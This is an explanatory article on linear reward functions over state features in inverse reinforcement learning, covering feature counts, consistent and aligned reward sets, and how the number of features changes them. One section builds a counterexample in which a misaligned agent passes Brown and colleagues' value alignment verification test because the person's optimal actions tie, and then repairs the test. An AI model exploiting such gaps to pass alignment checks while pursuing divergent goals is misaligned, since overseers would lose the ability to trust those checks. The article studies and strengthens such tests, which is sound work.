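# Linear reward functions over state features, and how the number of features shapes the set of aligned rewards

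## What does it mean for a reward to be linear in features?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and reward. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in. It is linear in features when that number is a weighted sum of a fixed list of measurements, called features. A designer picks the features, for example whether a car has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane. The weights set how much each feature counts. Researchers use this form to infer what people want from their behaviour, to teach robots by demonstration, and to check whether an agent's goals agree with those of the person it serves. The number of features, usually written k, affects how hard each of these tasks is.

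### States, actions and policies

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, and the probabilities of each possible next state, which depend only on the current state and action. The reward function R assigns each state s a number R(s). A policy π assigns each state either a single action or a probability for each action.

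An agent receives a reward at every step, and its total reward is the sum of these rewards, usually discounted. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 after one step and 8.1 after two. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The value of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

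Q-values let us compare single actions. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the value of starting in state s, taking action a once, and then following the policy. In each state, an optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q-value.

### The reward as a weighted sum

A feature map φ describes each state by k numbers, φ₁(s) to φₖ(s). The weight vector w holds k weights, one per feature. The reward is then

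R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

where the dot stands for "multiply matching entries and add".

A small problem doesn't need a linear reward function because a table can list the reward for each state, but a table can't cover infinitely many states. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), an early paper on inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell used tables for finite sets of states and a linear approximation for potentially infinite ones. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction to their work, gives a simple example of how a feature condenses information, by recording a car's average speed instead of its location at every time step.

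*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used the same linear form as Ng and Russell (2000) in a method for learning from demonstrations. A driver trades off following distance, speed, the kerb, pedestrians and a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the weights, so they took the features as known and the weights as unknown. They added in a footnote that the true reward in driving is perhaps "personal happiness", and that the difficulty is expressing happiness as a function of the states. Whoever chooses the features still has to solve that second problem, because the linear form does not.

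### Why a policy's value is its weights times its feature counts

Abbeel and Ng derive the property that makes the form so convenient. Write s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for the states the agent passes through, and E for the expectation. Then the value of a policy π is

E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

= E[w·φ(s₀) + γ w·φ(s₁) + γ² w·φ(s₂) + …]

= E[w·(φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …)]

= w·E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

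= w·μ(π).

The second line substitutes the linear form for R. The third moves w outside the sum, just as 3a + 3b = 3(a + b), because the weights are the same at every step. The fourth moves w outside the expectation, because multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its average by the same constant. This leaves μ(π), a list of k numbers called the policy's feature counts. Each number is how much of one feature the policy accumulates on average, with later steps discounted. Feature counts are also called feature expectations or successor features.

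The environment and the policy now affect the value only through k numbers, the feature counts. If two policies have the same feature counts, they have the same value under every choice of weights, even if they take very different actions. If their feature counts are within a distance ε of each other and the weight vector has length at most 1, their values differ by at most ε. This is how Abbeel and Ng can guarantee a policy that performs about as well as the expert, even though their algorithm may never find the expert's actual weights.

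### A robot with three routes

In a made-up example, a robot has to cross a floor of white and grey cells to reach a goal. The first feature equals 1 on white cells, and the second equals 1 on grey cells. There is no discounting, and a run ends when the robot reaches the goal or after ten steps, which keeps the sums finite. The feature counts are therefore the numbers of white and grey cells the robot enters. The floor's owner dislikes delay a little and grey cells a good deal more, so the weights are w = (−1, −4).

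| Route | White cells | Grey cells | Value under (−1, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 1 | −1 − 4 = −5 |
| Long | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The long route is best. For someone who minds grey cells no more than white ones, the weights would be (−1, −1), and the short route would be best, with a value of −2. The counts in the middle columns don't change with the weights, so the person can re-score the routes without planning them again. The weights that make the long route best form a region with straight edges.

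Mixtures work the same way. If the robot tosses a fair coin at the start and takes the short route on heads and the long one on tails, its feature counts are the average of the two routes' counts, (2, 0.5), and its value is −4, halfway between −5 and −3.

### How to compute feature counts

Feature counts obey the same step-by-step rule as Q-values. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on choosing the most informative demonstrations, write the rule for Q-values as

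Q(s, a) = R(s) + γE[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the value of continuing from there under the policy. In words, the value of an action is the reward here plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. Putting features in the place of rewards gives

μ(s, a) = φ(s) + γE[μ(s′, a′)],

where a′ is the action the policy takes in s′. This amounts to k copies of the ordinary calculation, each of which treats one feature as if it were the whole reward.

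Brown and Niekum work with a grid of six cells, two rows of three, in which the top left cell is the goal, the top middle cell is grey and the other cells are white. They set γ = 0.9. Start at the top right and take the detour along the bottom row. Working backwards from the goal, which contributes (1, 0), the cell before it has counts (1, 0) + 0.9 × (1, 0) = (1.9, 0). The next one back has (2.71, 0), the next (3.439, 0), and the starting cell about (4.10, 0). Now go straight through the grey cell. That cell has counts (0, 1) + 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 1), and the starting cell has (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0.9, 1) = (1.81, 0.9). Under the weights (−1, −4) the detour is worth about −4.10 and the direct path −5.41, so the detour wins here too. (Their convention counts the starting cell and the route table above does not. Since every route from a given start includes that cell, the comparison comes out the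 same.)

When paths can loop, there is no last cell to start from, so we solve for the feature counts of all states together. Let Φ be the feature matrix, with one row per state and one column per feature, and let T be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the policy. The matrix M of feature counts satisfies M = Φ + γTM, so M = (I − γT)⁻¹Φ, where I is the identity matrix. For a given policy, M therefore does not depend on the reward weights.

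A third method works when the probabilities are unknown. One observes the agent over several runs, adds up the discounted features along each run, and averages the totals. Abbeel and Ng estimate their expert's counts this way. Real runs must end at some step H, and if features lie between 0 and 1, stopping there omits at most γ^H/(1 − γ) from each count. At γ = 0.99, stopping after about 690 steps omits at most 0.1 per feature.

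### Scaling the weights, and the rank of the feature matrix

Multiplying w by a positive number doesn't change behaviour. If the robot's owner had weights (−2, −8), the three routes would be worth −10, −6 and −20. Every value doubles, so the order stays the same and the long route is still best. The factor has to be positive because multiplying by zero makes all three routes tie, and multiplying by minus one changes the original weights to (1, 4), which reverses the order and makes waiting best. Behaviour therefore depends on the direction of w, not its length, so comparing two raw weight vectors can mislead. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, a study of tests for whether an agent's goals match a person's, point out that rescaling can make two rewards look arbitrarily far apart even though both lead to the same optimal policy. They put rewards on a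 common scale before comparing them by size.

Adding the same amount to the reward of every state can change how policies rank. In a process that never ends, a bonus of c per step adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. But the three routes have different lengths, so the bonus adds more to the longer ones. A bonus of 2 per cell turns the weights (−1, −4) into (1, −2). The routes are then worth −1, 3 and 10, and the robot does best by staying on white cells until time runs out.

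The number of features can also overstate how much the reward function can vary. Suppose the robot's designer adds a third feature, "dark", which equals 1 on exactly the grey cells. Now k is 3, but the weights (−1, −4, 0), (−1, 0, −4) and (−1, −2, −2) all give −1 on white cells and −4 on grey ones. They describe the same reward function, so no observation of the robot could tell them apart. A third feature that equals 1 on every cell would also be redundant, though less obviously, because it is the sum of the white and grey features.

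The rank of the feature matrix is the number of columns left after deleting, one at a time, every column that is a weighted sum of the other remaining columns. It is 2 in both of the cases just described. Brown and colleagues show that dropping dependent columns in this way does not affect the predicted alignment of any policy. The rank cannot exceed k or the number of states, so a designer who lists fifty measurements for a grid of six cells has at most six linearly independent features.

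### Is linearity "not restrictive"?

Brown and Niekum write that the linear assumption "is not restrictive", because the features may be nonlinear functions of the state. Brown and colleagues repeat the claim and add that the features can be arbitrarily complex. Yet in the closing discussion of the same paper, they call a linear reward over features shared by human and robot the "biggest assumption" they make. Both remarks are defensible, because a linear reward can represent complex preferences if the features are chosen freely, but a human's reward may not be linear in the particular features the robot uses.

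Any reward function on a finite set of states can be written exactly as a linear function of some set of features. One way is to give every state its own indicator feature, which equals 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and to use the state's reward as the weight. This works for every state reward, but k, the number of features, then equals the number of states, and the weights simply list each state's reward. Another way is to use the reward itself as the only feature, with a weight of 1. Then k is 1, but the designer must already know the reward to define the feature. Linearity therefore excludes no reward function if the features can be chosen after seeing the reward.

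In practice the features are chosen first, and the linear form then greatly restricts which rewards can be expressed. A reward on n states has n free values, but features of rank r can express only an r-dimensional subspace of these rewards. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a 128 by 128 grid (16,384 states), which they divided into 64 square blocks with one indicator feature per block. The 64 weights can express only rewards that are constant within each block. This did no harm in the experiment because they generated the true rewards block by block, giving each block a 10 per cent chance of carrying a reward. In another version, they told the algorithm in advance which blocks mattered. This reduced the number of features, k, from 64 to six or seven on average and still did no harm, because the experimenters supplied information that would otherwise have come from the data.

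A reward can fail to be linear in a set of features because one is missing. Suppose some of the robot's cells are wet. The person assigns −1 to a dry white cell, −4 to a dry grey one, −2 to a wet white one and −10 to a wet grey one, where the robot skids. With only the features white, grey and wet, the first three rewards require the weights (−1, −4, −1), which give −5 for the wet grey cell, so no weights fit all four. Adding a fourth feature, equal to 1 only on cells that are both wet and grey, with a weight of −5 gives the correct reward. The reward is now linear in its features even though the effect of water depends on colour, because the new feature is a nonlinear combination of grey and wet. Adding such features can make k large. A designer who wants to allow for every combination of ten yes-or-no properties needs 1,024 features.

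Approximate features may be good enough. If the true reward is w·φ(s) plus an error in each state, Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm falls short of the expert by at most a constant times the largest error. Even small errors can add up, because over an endless run an error repeated at every step can shift a policy's value by up to 1/(1 − γ) times its size, or 100 times at the γ = 0.99 of their grid experiments. The bound also depends on the worst state, so it guarantees little if the features are accurate nearly everywhere but badly wrong in one state.

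The linear form is therefore "not restrictive" as notation, but any particular short list of features does restrict which rewards it can express. Other researchers have treated the choice of features as a problem to solve. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* replaces the weighted sum with a flexible statistical model over the feature values. Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli keep a linear combination but construct its features from the expert's demonstrations, so nobody has to specify them beforehand.

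The plain linear form is still in common use. Courses on inverse reinforcement learning teach it. A McGill University course (2024) presents Abbeel and Ng's matching of feature counts, and Oh's robotics lectures, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cover the linear approximation for infinite state spaces. Researchers have moved from using it to learn a reward to using it to choose demonstrations that teach one and to test whether an agent's reward is aligned. A designer no longer has to supply the features, since Brown and colleagues allow for a deep neural network that computes them and a final linear layer that supplies the weights.

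## Which rewards fit a behaviour, and which of them are aligned?

Suppose an observer who doesn't know the robot's weights watches it take the long route around the grey cell. If the robot plans optimally, the observer can rule out (−1, −1), because the short route would have been best under those weights. The weight vectors that can't be ruled out this way form the policy's consistent reward set, which contains every weight vector under which the policy is optimal, possibly tied with others. Brown and Niekum call this set the behavioural equivalence class.

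Fitting a person's behaviour is a weaker condition than being aligned with the person. An agent's reward can fit everything the person does and still allow behaviour that is very bad for the person.

### From a policy to a list of inequalities

To check whether a policy π is optimal, we only need to consider changing one action at a time. π is optimal if, for every state s, every action a that π takes in s, and every other action b, taking a and then following π is at least as good as taking b and then following π. This follows from the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning.

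In terms of Q-values, the condition is Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, b). With a linear reward, each Q-value is the weights times the feature counts, so the condition becomes

w·μ(s, a) ≥ w·μ(s, b), or w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

The environment and π are known, so only w is unknown. For each choice of s, a and b, the weight vectors that satisfy the inequality form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, including the boundary itself. The consistent reward set is the intersection of all these half-spaces.

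Ng and Russell first derived this result, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and wrote it with matrices. The lectures by Oh give the steps. The reward R(s) of the current state is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it cancels from both sides and only the values of the next states matter. Let T_π be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and T_a the matrix for always taking action a. Then π is optimal if T_πV ≥ T_aV for every a, where V lists the values of the states under π. Since V = (I − γT_π)⁻¹R, this gives

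(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Replacing R with Φw turns the left side into (T_π − T_a)Mw, where M is the matrix of feature counts. A deterministic policy on n states with m actions gives n(m − 1) inequalities, one for each action the policy doesn't take in each state.

Brown and Niekum report that in their six-cell grid, two of these inequalities imply all the rest. There are fifteen in total, because the grid has five cells outside the goal and three rejected actions in each. The two inequalities constrain w₁, the weight on white cells, and w₂, the weight on grey ones. The first comes from the top right cell, where subtracting the direct path's feature counts from the detour's gives about (2.29, −0.9). Dividing by 0.9 gives the condition 2.539w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0. The second comes from the cell below the goal, where moving up has counts of (1.9, 0), while bumping into the wall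 once and then moving up has (2.71, 0). The policy moves up at once, so −0.81w₁ ≥ 0, which means that w₁ can't be positive.

The inequalities require knowing the whole policy, because μ(s, b) describes what happens when the agent takes b and then follows π. Lopes and Melo (2019) object in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* that a learner who sees only a few actions often can't know what π would do elsewhere. A learner that knows the feature counts but sees only part of the behaviour can use only the inequalities for the states it has seen. Brown and Niekum give an example in which the demonstration doesn't start in the top right cell. This demonstration shows that w₂ ≤ w₁ ≤ 0. These weights fill a wedge of 45 degrees, compared with 21.5 degrees for the full policy. The weights (−1, −1) lie on the edge of the wider wedge and fit the demonstration, but from the top right cell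 they give the direct path a higher return (−2.71) than the detour (−4.10).

### Why the region is a cone

Since positive rescaling leaves behaviour unchanged, the region contains every positive multiple of each of its weight vectors. If two weight vectors satisfy the inequalities, their sum does too, because the sum of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. A set with these properties is a convex cone. It extends from the origin without end and contains the line segment between any two of its points.

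The cone always contains the zero vector, because 0 ≥ 0 holds in every row. A reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, so it fits any behaviour. Lopes and Melo point out that it satisfies the constraints trivially. Ng and Russell identified this kind of degeneracy, in which many rewards explain the same behaviour, as a key issue for inverse reinforcement learning.

A cone can also be flat. If a policy sometimes takes a and sometimes takes b in the same state s, both actions must be optimal, so w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) must be zero. All the remaining weights then lie on a single hyperplane, unless a and b have the same feature counts. Brown and Niekum found that this makes an earlier teaching algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes stop too early. The algorithm measures a learner's uncertainty by the volume of the region, and a flat region has no volume, even though the remaining weights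 may span up to k − 1 dimensions.

### Policies as points and weights as directions

We can also draw each policy as a point in feature-count space, with its feature counts as coordinates. The three routes are the points (1, 1), (3, 0) and (10, 0). Random mixtures of the routes are weighted averages of these points, so the available policies fill a triangle. In general, they fill the convex hull of the points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

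A weight vector w gives a direction, and the value w·μ measures how far the point μ lies along it, so the optimal policy is the one whose point lies furthest in that direction. For almost every direction, this point is a single corner. Each corner is therefore optimal for its own cone of weights, and together the cones cover every direction.

For the long route to be the only best one, it has to beat the short route and it has to beat waiting:

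(3, 0) − (1, 1) = (2, −1), so 2w₁ − w₂ > 0;

(3, 0) − (10, 0) = (−7, 0), so −7w₁ > 0, which means that w₁ is negative.

These weights lie between the directions (0, −1) and (−1, −2). The angle between these directions is arctan(1/2) = 26.6 degrees, or 7.4 per cent of the full circle.

| Route | Corner | Angle of the triangle there | Angle of the cone of weights | Share of all directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
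| Short | (1, 1) | 20.2° | 159.8° | 44.4% |
| Long | (3, 0) | 153.4° | 26.6° | 7.4% |
| Wait | (10, 0) | 6.3° | 173.7° | 48.2% |

In each row the two angles add up to 180 degrees, because the edges of the cone are perpendicular to the two sides of the triangle that meet at the corner. A blunter corner therefore has a narrower cone. The long route is a compromise between a shorter path and a cleaner one, and only a narrow range of trade-offs makes it best, so an observer learns more about the weights from seeing it than from seeing either of the other routes. The percentages hold only if all directions are equally likely. Most people dislike delay, and an observer who knew that would assign a probability much lower than 48.2 per cent to the weights that make waiting best.

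Fewer weights fit a policy that isn't a corner of the triangle. The even mixture of the short and long routes, at (2, 0.5), is the midpoint of one side. Apart from zero, the only weights that fit it are positive multiples of (−1, −2), for which the two routes tie. If the robot chooses among all three routes at random, its policy is inside the triangle, and only zero weights fit it.

### Weights that fit but permit something else

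The zero reward is easy to exclude by hand, but rewards on the edges of the cone cause the same problem. For example, under the weights (0, −1), grey cells are bad and delay doesn't matter. The long route and waiting are both worth 0, while the short route is worth −1. The long route is optimal, so these weights fit the behaviour, but waiting until time runs out is also optimal. If the robot waits, the owner loses 7, because under the owner's weights of (−1, −4), waiting is worth −10 and the long route is worth −3.

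Brown and Niekum missed this case. They state in Proposition 1 that a learner loses nothing by using any weights in the consistent reward set, provided the reward is not the same in every state. But on their own grid, the weights (0, −1) satisfy both inequalities and give different rewards to white and grey cells. An agent with these weights could stay in the top right cell forever. With γ = 0.9, someone whose weights are (−1, −4) would value that at −10 instead of −4.10. Brown and Niekum assume that an agent splits ties evenly, which would make this agent wander among the white cells until it reached the goal by chance, but the delay would still leave the person worse off. Excluding constant rewards is therefore not enough. Brown and colleagues noted two years later that a reward on the boundary can have several optimal policies, some of them bad for the person.

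One remedy, used by Lopes and Melo, is to look for a reward under which each demonstrated action beats its alternatives by at least a fixed margin. This excludes the zero reward whenever a demonstrated action has an alternative, but it can't determine what happens in states that the demonstration leaves out. In their example, an agent in state 1 can move to state 2 or state 3. From state 2 it can move to state 4 or state 5, and states 3, 4 and 5 have no exits. The target rewards are 1 in state 3, 2 in state 5 and 0 elsewhere. The teacher shows only the move from state 2 to state 5. The learner then chooses a reward of 1 in every state except state 4, where the reward is slightly lower. This fits the demonstration with the required margin, but it makes the two moves from state 1 equally good. Under the target reward with γ = 0.9, the path through state 2 to state 5 is worth 16.2 and the move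 to state 3 is worth 9. A learner that chooses between them with equal probability gets 12.6 on average, 3.6 less than the best it could get.

### The aligned reward set

Alignment requires that nothing the agent might do, if it optimises its own reward, is suboptimal for the person. Brown and colleagues define the aligned reward set of a reward R as all rewards R′ whose every optimal policy is also optimal under R. If OPT(R) stands for the set of policies that are optimal under R, the condition is

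OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R).

The condition applies in only one direction. If a person doesn't care whether tea or coffee comes first, an agent that always makes tea first serves them well. But if the person cares and the agent is indifferent, the agent might choose the wrong order. Lopes and Melo use a stricter relation, policy equivalence, which requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policy.

To test for alignment, Brown and colleagues replace "at least" with "more than". For every state s, every action a that is optimal for the person and every action b that isn't, they require

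w′·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0,

where w′ is the agent's weight vector and μ comes from an optimal policy of the person. The region that satisfies all these inequalities is the aligned reward polytope. (It is a cone without its boundary, although mathematicians often keep the word "polytope" for shapes of limited size.) The differences μ(s, a) − μ(s, b) are the rows of the constraint matrix Δ, and an agent passes when every entry of Δw′ is positive, which turns the definition into a test that a person could give to an agent.

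In the route example, the choices are whole routes and Δ has the rows (2, −1) and (−7, 0). The last column of the table gives the most the owner could lose, measured with the weights (−1, −4).

| Agent's weights | Entries of Δw′ | Best routes for the agent | Owner's largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −5) | 1, 14 | Long | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | −1, 7 | Short | 2 |
| (−1, −2) | 0, 7 | Short or long | 2 |
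| (0, −1) | 1, 0 | Long or wait | 7 |
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | Any | 7 |

The agent with weights (−2, −5) passes the test although its weights are not a multiple of the owner's. Its penalty for grey cells is relatively smaller than the owner's, but not by enough to change its route. The last three agents' rewards fit the owner's behaviour, but all three agents fail the test, as they should.

### The proof of Lemma 1

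Brown and colleagues state in Lemma 1 that every weight vector in the aligned reward polytope gives an aligned reward. Their proof starts with an agent whose weights w′ satisfy all the strict inequalities. The feature counts come from the person's optimal policy, π.

The product w′·μ(s, a) is the value, under the agent's reward, of taking action a in state s and then following π. The inequalities therefore mean that replacing an action the person finds optimal with one they find suboptimal always makes π worse under the agent's reward.

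By the policy improvement theorem, π is optimal under the agent's reward if no change of a single action improves it under that reward. The values computed with π are then the agent's optimal values. In every state, each action that is suboptimal for the person has a lower value than π's action, so every optimal policy of the agent uses only actions that are optimal for the person. Any such policy is optimal for the person, as alignment requires.

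The argument is sound if the person has exactly one optimal action in each state, because the inequalities then cover every possible change of action. The converse is also true. An aligned agent must have π as its only optimal policy, so π's action must be strictly better than each alternative and every inequality must hold. Without ties, the polytope and the aligned reward set are therefore the same.

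The step that uses the policy improvement theorem has a gap when actions tie. The theorem requires a comparison with every action, but the polytope's inequalities compare optimal actions only with suboptimal ones. If two actions are both optimal for the person, no inequality limits how much the agent may prefer one to the other. Switching between them could improve π under the agent's reward, in which case π isn't optimal for the agent and the values computed with π aren't the agent's optimal values.

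### A misaligned agent that passes

A small example shows that the gap can let a misaligned agent through. The reader can check each number by hand.

An agent starts in state s₀, where action a leads to state x and action b leads to state s. From s, one action leads to y₁ and another to y₂. The discount factor is 0.9. There are three features, one for each of the states x, y₁ and y₂, and each feature equals 1 in its state and 0 elsewhere. After reaching one of those three states, the agent gets no further reward.

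The person has weights w = (2, 1, 1). Going to x takes one step and is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Going through s to either y₁ or y₂ takes two steps and is worth 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. The person therefore prefers a in s₀ and is indifferent in s. If the person splits the tie evenly, the feature counts are

μ(s₀, a) = (0.9, 0, 0),

μ(s₀, b) = 0.81 × (0, 0.5, 0.5) = (0, 0.405, 0.405).

The only row of Δ is their difference, (0.9, −0.405, −0.405). State s adds no row, because neither of its actions is suboptimal.

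An agent with weights w′ = (0.5, 10, −10) scores 0.45 − 4.05 + 4.05 = 0.45. The score is positive, so the agent passes, but passing doesn't establish how it would behave.

| Plan | Value to the person | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| a, to x | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| b, then y₁ | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| b, then y₂ | 0.81 | −8.1 |
| b, then a fair coin | 0.81 | 0 |

The agent takes b and then goes to y₁, which leaves the person worse off by 1.8 − 0.81 = 0.99. The test compares a with taking b and then tossing a coin, which the agent does rank below a. But the agent would never toss the coin, because it has a strong preference about the outcome.

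The loss can be far greater than 0.99. If the person's weights are instead (2, −100, −100), the person still prefers a in s₀ and is still indifferent in s, so Δ is unchanged and the same agent passes with the same score. The person's loss from the agent's behaviour is now 1.8 + 81 = 82.8.

A fixed rule for breaking ties doesn't help. If the person always chooses y₂ when indifferent, the row becomes (0.9, 0, −0.81) and the agent passes with a score of 0.45 + 8.1 = 8.55. If the person always chooses y₁, the row becomes (0.9, −0.81, 0) and the agent fails with −7.65, but its mirror image (0.5, −10, 10), which is just as badly misaligned, passes with 8.55.

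Many ties are harmless. On a grid of white cells, moving right and then up often ties with moving up and then right, because both paths have the same feature counts. They also tie under any other agent's weights, so no agent prefers one to the other. A tie can cause trouble only if the plans have different feature counts but happen to have equal value under the person's weights. If an experimenter draws the weights at random from a continuous range, the chance of such a tie is zero. But one can easily arise if the person is really indifferent between the plans, or if a designer tends to choose round numbers for the weights.

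This may be why the problem has not shown up in experiments. *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, a 2022 reproduction with new code, reports high accuracy and low rates of false positives and false negatives across several kinds of gridworld. Those results are compatible with the counterexample if harmful ties were rare in the grids. The conference page for the paper by Brown and colleagues carried no erratum in March 2026, and they last revised the preprint in June 2021.

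### How to repair the lemma

The lemma becomes true if the inequalities must hold for every deterministic optimal policy of the person, and not just for one optimal policy. In the example, there are two such policies, one that goes to y₁ from s and one that goes to y₂. They give the rows

(0.9, −0.81, 0) and (0.9, 0, −0.81).

The agent (0.5, 10, −10) scores −7.65 and 8.55, so it fails. It passed the row that was the average of these two because the positive score outweighed the negative one.

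To prove the general case, suppose that w′ satisfies all the inequalities for every deterministic policy that is optimal for the person. Now restrict the agent to actions that are optimal for the person, and let π be the best deterministic policy under this restriction, by the agent's reward. Any policy that obeys the restriction is optimal for the person, so the inequalities hold for π.

The agent cannot improve π by changing one action. Changing to another action that is optimal for the person can't help, because π is already the agent's best policy among those that use only such actions. Changing to an action that is suboptimal for the person is strictly worse for the agent, by the inequalities for π. So π is optimal for the agent among all policies. The strict inequalities also mean that no action suboptimal for the person is ever optimal for the agent, so the agent's reward is aligned.

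This repair can take a lot of computation. If the person is indifferent between two actions in each of twenty states, there are 2²⁰ (over a million) deterministic optimal policies, although many may produce the same rows. When the agent's weights are known, one can get an exact answer with less computation by planning once with w′, using only the actions that are optimal for the person, and then checking whether the resulting action in each state strictly beats every action that is suboptimal for the person. The check is no longer a fixed list of inequalities, though, because the policy to check depends on w′.

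### Aligned rewards need not form a convex region

The repaired inequalities are sufficient for alignment, but they aren't always necessary when there are ties. If the person's weights in the same environment are changed to (0.5, 1, 1), going to x is worth 0.45 and going through s is worth 0.81, whichever way the agent turns there. An agent is then aligned if it strictly prefers b to a in s₀, whether because of its reward for y₁ or its reward for y₂.

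An agent with weights (0, 1, −10) goes to y₁, which is worth 0.81 to it, while x is worth 0. An agent with weights (0, −10, 1) goes to y₂ for the same value. Both agents are aligned. The average of their weights is (0, −4.5, −4.5), which makes going through s worth −3.645 and going to x worth 0. An agent with these weights goes to x, and the person loses 0.81 − 0.45 = 0.36.

So a point halfway between two aligned weight vectors can be misaligned, which means the aligned reward set is not convex. Here it is the union of two half-spaces, one where 0.81w′₂ > 0.9w′₁ and one where 0.81w′₃ > 0.9w′₁. The repaired test requires both inequalities and rejects both aligned agents. The original test, with the tie split evenly, also rejects them, with scores of −3.645.

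Choosing different rows can't solve this, because a list of linear inequalities that must all hold always describes a convex region. Any such test will either reject one of the two aligned agents or accept the misaligned average. The repaired test rejects an aligned agent, which is the safer mistake, and never accepts a misaligned one.

Ties also make the aligned reward set differ from the consistent reward set. The person in the earlier example has weights (2, 1, 1) and tosses a coin in s. An agent with weights (2, 1, 0.5) takes a in s₀, as the person wants, and is aligned. But its weights don't fit the person's policy, because under them the agent should always choose y₁ in s. The zero reward fits the policy but isn't aligned, so neither set contains the other.

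### Approximate alignment

Exact alignment can be too strict. Suppose the robot's owner has weights (−1, −1.99). The short route is then worth −2.99 and the long one −3. A robot with weights (−1, −2.01) takes the long route and fails the exact test, even though that route is worth only 0.01 less to the owner. The test doesn't distinguish this robot from one that waits until time runs out.

Brown and colleagues therefore define ε-alignment. An agent's policy π′ is ε-aligned with a reward R if, from every state s,

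V*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε,

where V*(s) is the highest value that any policy can reach from s under R, and V^π′(s) is the value of π′ under the same reward. The person's reward measures the loss, and the worst state decides the result. An agent that performs perfectly from every state except one, where it loses 5, is 5-aligned and no better. Setting ε = 0 gives exact alignment. In the tie example with the person's weights (2, 1, 1), the misaligned agent's policy is 0.99-aligned, since s₀ is the only state where it loses anything.

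Their Lemma 2 shows that any policy that is optimal for the agent is ε-aligned with the person if the person's reward and the agent's reward differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state. Let δ be the largest difference between the two rewards in any state. As with errors in the features, switching from one reward to the other changes the value of any policy by at most δ/(1 − γ). Switching from the person's reward to the agent's therefore lowers the value of the person's optimal policy by at most δ/(1 − γ). Replacing that policy with the agent's optimal policy can't lower the value, because the agent's policy is optimal under the agent's reward. Switching back to the person's reward lowers the value by at most another δ/(1 − γ). The total loss is at most 2δ/(1 − γ), which is no more than ε when δ is at most ε(1 − γ)/2.

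The argument relies only on comparing values, so it holds even when actions are tied. But it requires the rewards to be very similar when the agent looks far ahead. For ε = 1, the rewards may differ by up to 0.05 per state at γ = 0.9, but only by up to 0.005 at γ = 0.99. If every feature vector has length at most 1, the rewards stay within this limit whenever the distance between the two weight vectors does.

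The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An agent with weights (4, 2, 2) behaves exactly as a person with weights (2, 1, 1) would want, but their rewards differ by 2 in state x, so at γ = 0.9 the lemma only bounds the loss at 40. Putting both sets of weights on a common scale removes the difference in this case, but not for the robot with weights (−2, −5) and its owner with weights (−1, −4), even though both prefer the same route.

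## What happens to these sets as k grows?

Adding a feature can enlarge or shrink the set of aligned rewards. The effect depends less on k than on whether the agent also gets new options. If a robot's available routes stay the same, an extra weight often lets its reward differ from the owner's in a new way without changing the route it takes. If each new feature comes with a new decision, the share of weights that are aligned can halve each time, because the robot must get that decision right too.

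### Directions that no constraint touches

Suppose the designer adds a third feature, which equals 1 on wet cells. One white cell on the long route is wet and the other cells are dry. The owner slightly dislikes wet cells, so the weights are now (−1, −4, −1).

| Route | White cells | Grey cells | Wet cells | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Long | 3 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
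| Wait | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The long route is still best, and the constraint matrix Δ has the rows (2, −1, 1) and (−7, 0, 1). Two rows can't fix the direction of three weights. Moving w′ along (1, 9, 7) leaves both entries of Δw′ unchanged, because 2 − 9 + 7 = 0 and −7 + 7 = 0. Adding (1, 9, 7) to the owner's weights gives (0, 5, 6). An agent with these weights likes grey cells and water and doesn't mind delay, but it values the three routes at 5, 6 and 0, so it still takes the long route, which it prefers by the same margins as the owner.

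In general, k − rank(Δ) independent directions are unconstrained. With N alternatives, at most N − 1 of the differences between them are independent, so three routes can constrain at most two directions. If the designer described the same three routes with ten features, at least eight directions would be unconstrained.

The aligned weights for the three routes fill a wedge whose edge runs along (1, 9, 7). The wedge has an angle of 41.4 degrees, or 11.5 per cent of all directions, compared with 7.4 per cent before the designer added the wet feature. It is wider because only the long route has the wet feature, which gives an agent that likes water a separate reason to take it.

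If every route had the same number of wet cells, the share of directions would have stayed at 7.4 per cent. If the third feature had been a copy of the white one, the share would have fallen to 5.4 per cent, even though the set of possible reward functions would have been the same as with two features. The share therefore depends on how the designer describes the cells, and it isn't the probability that a real agent is aligned.

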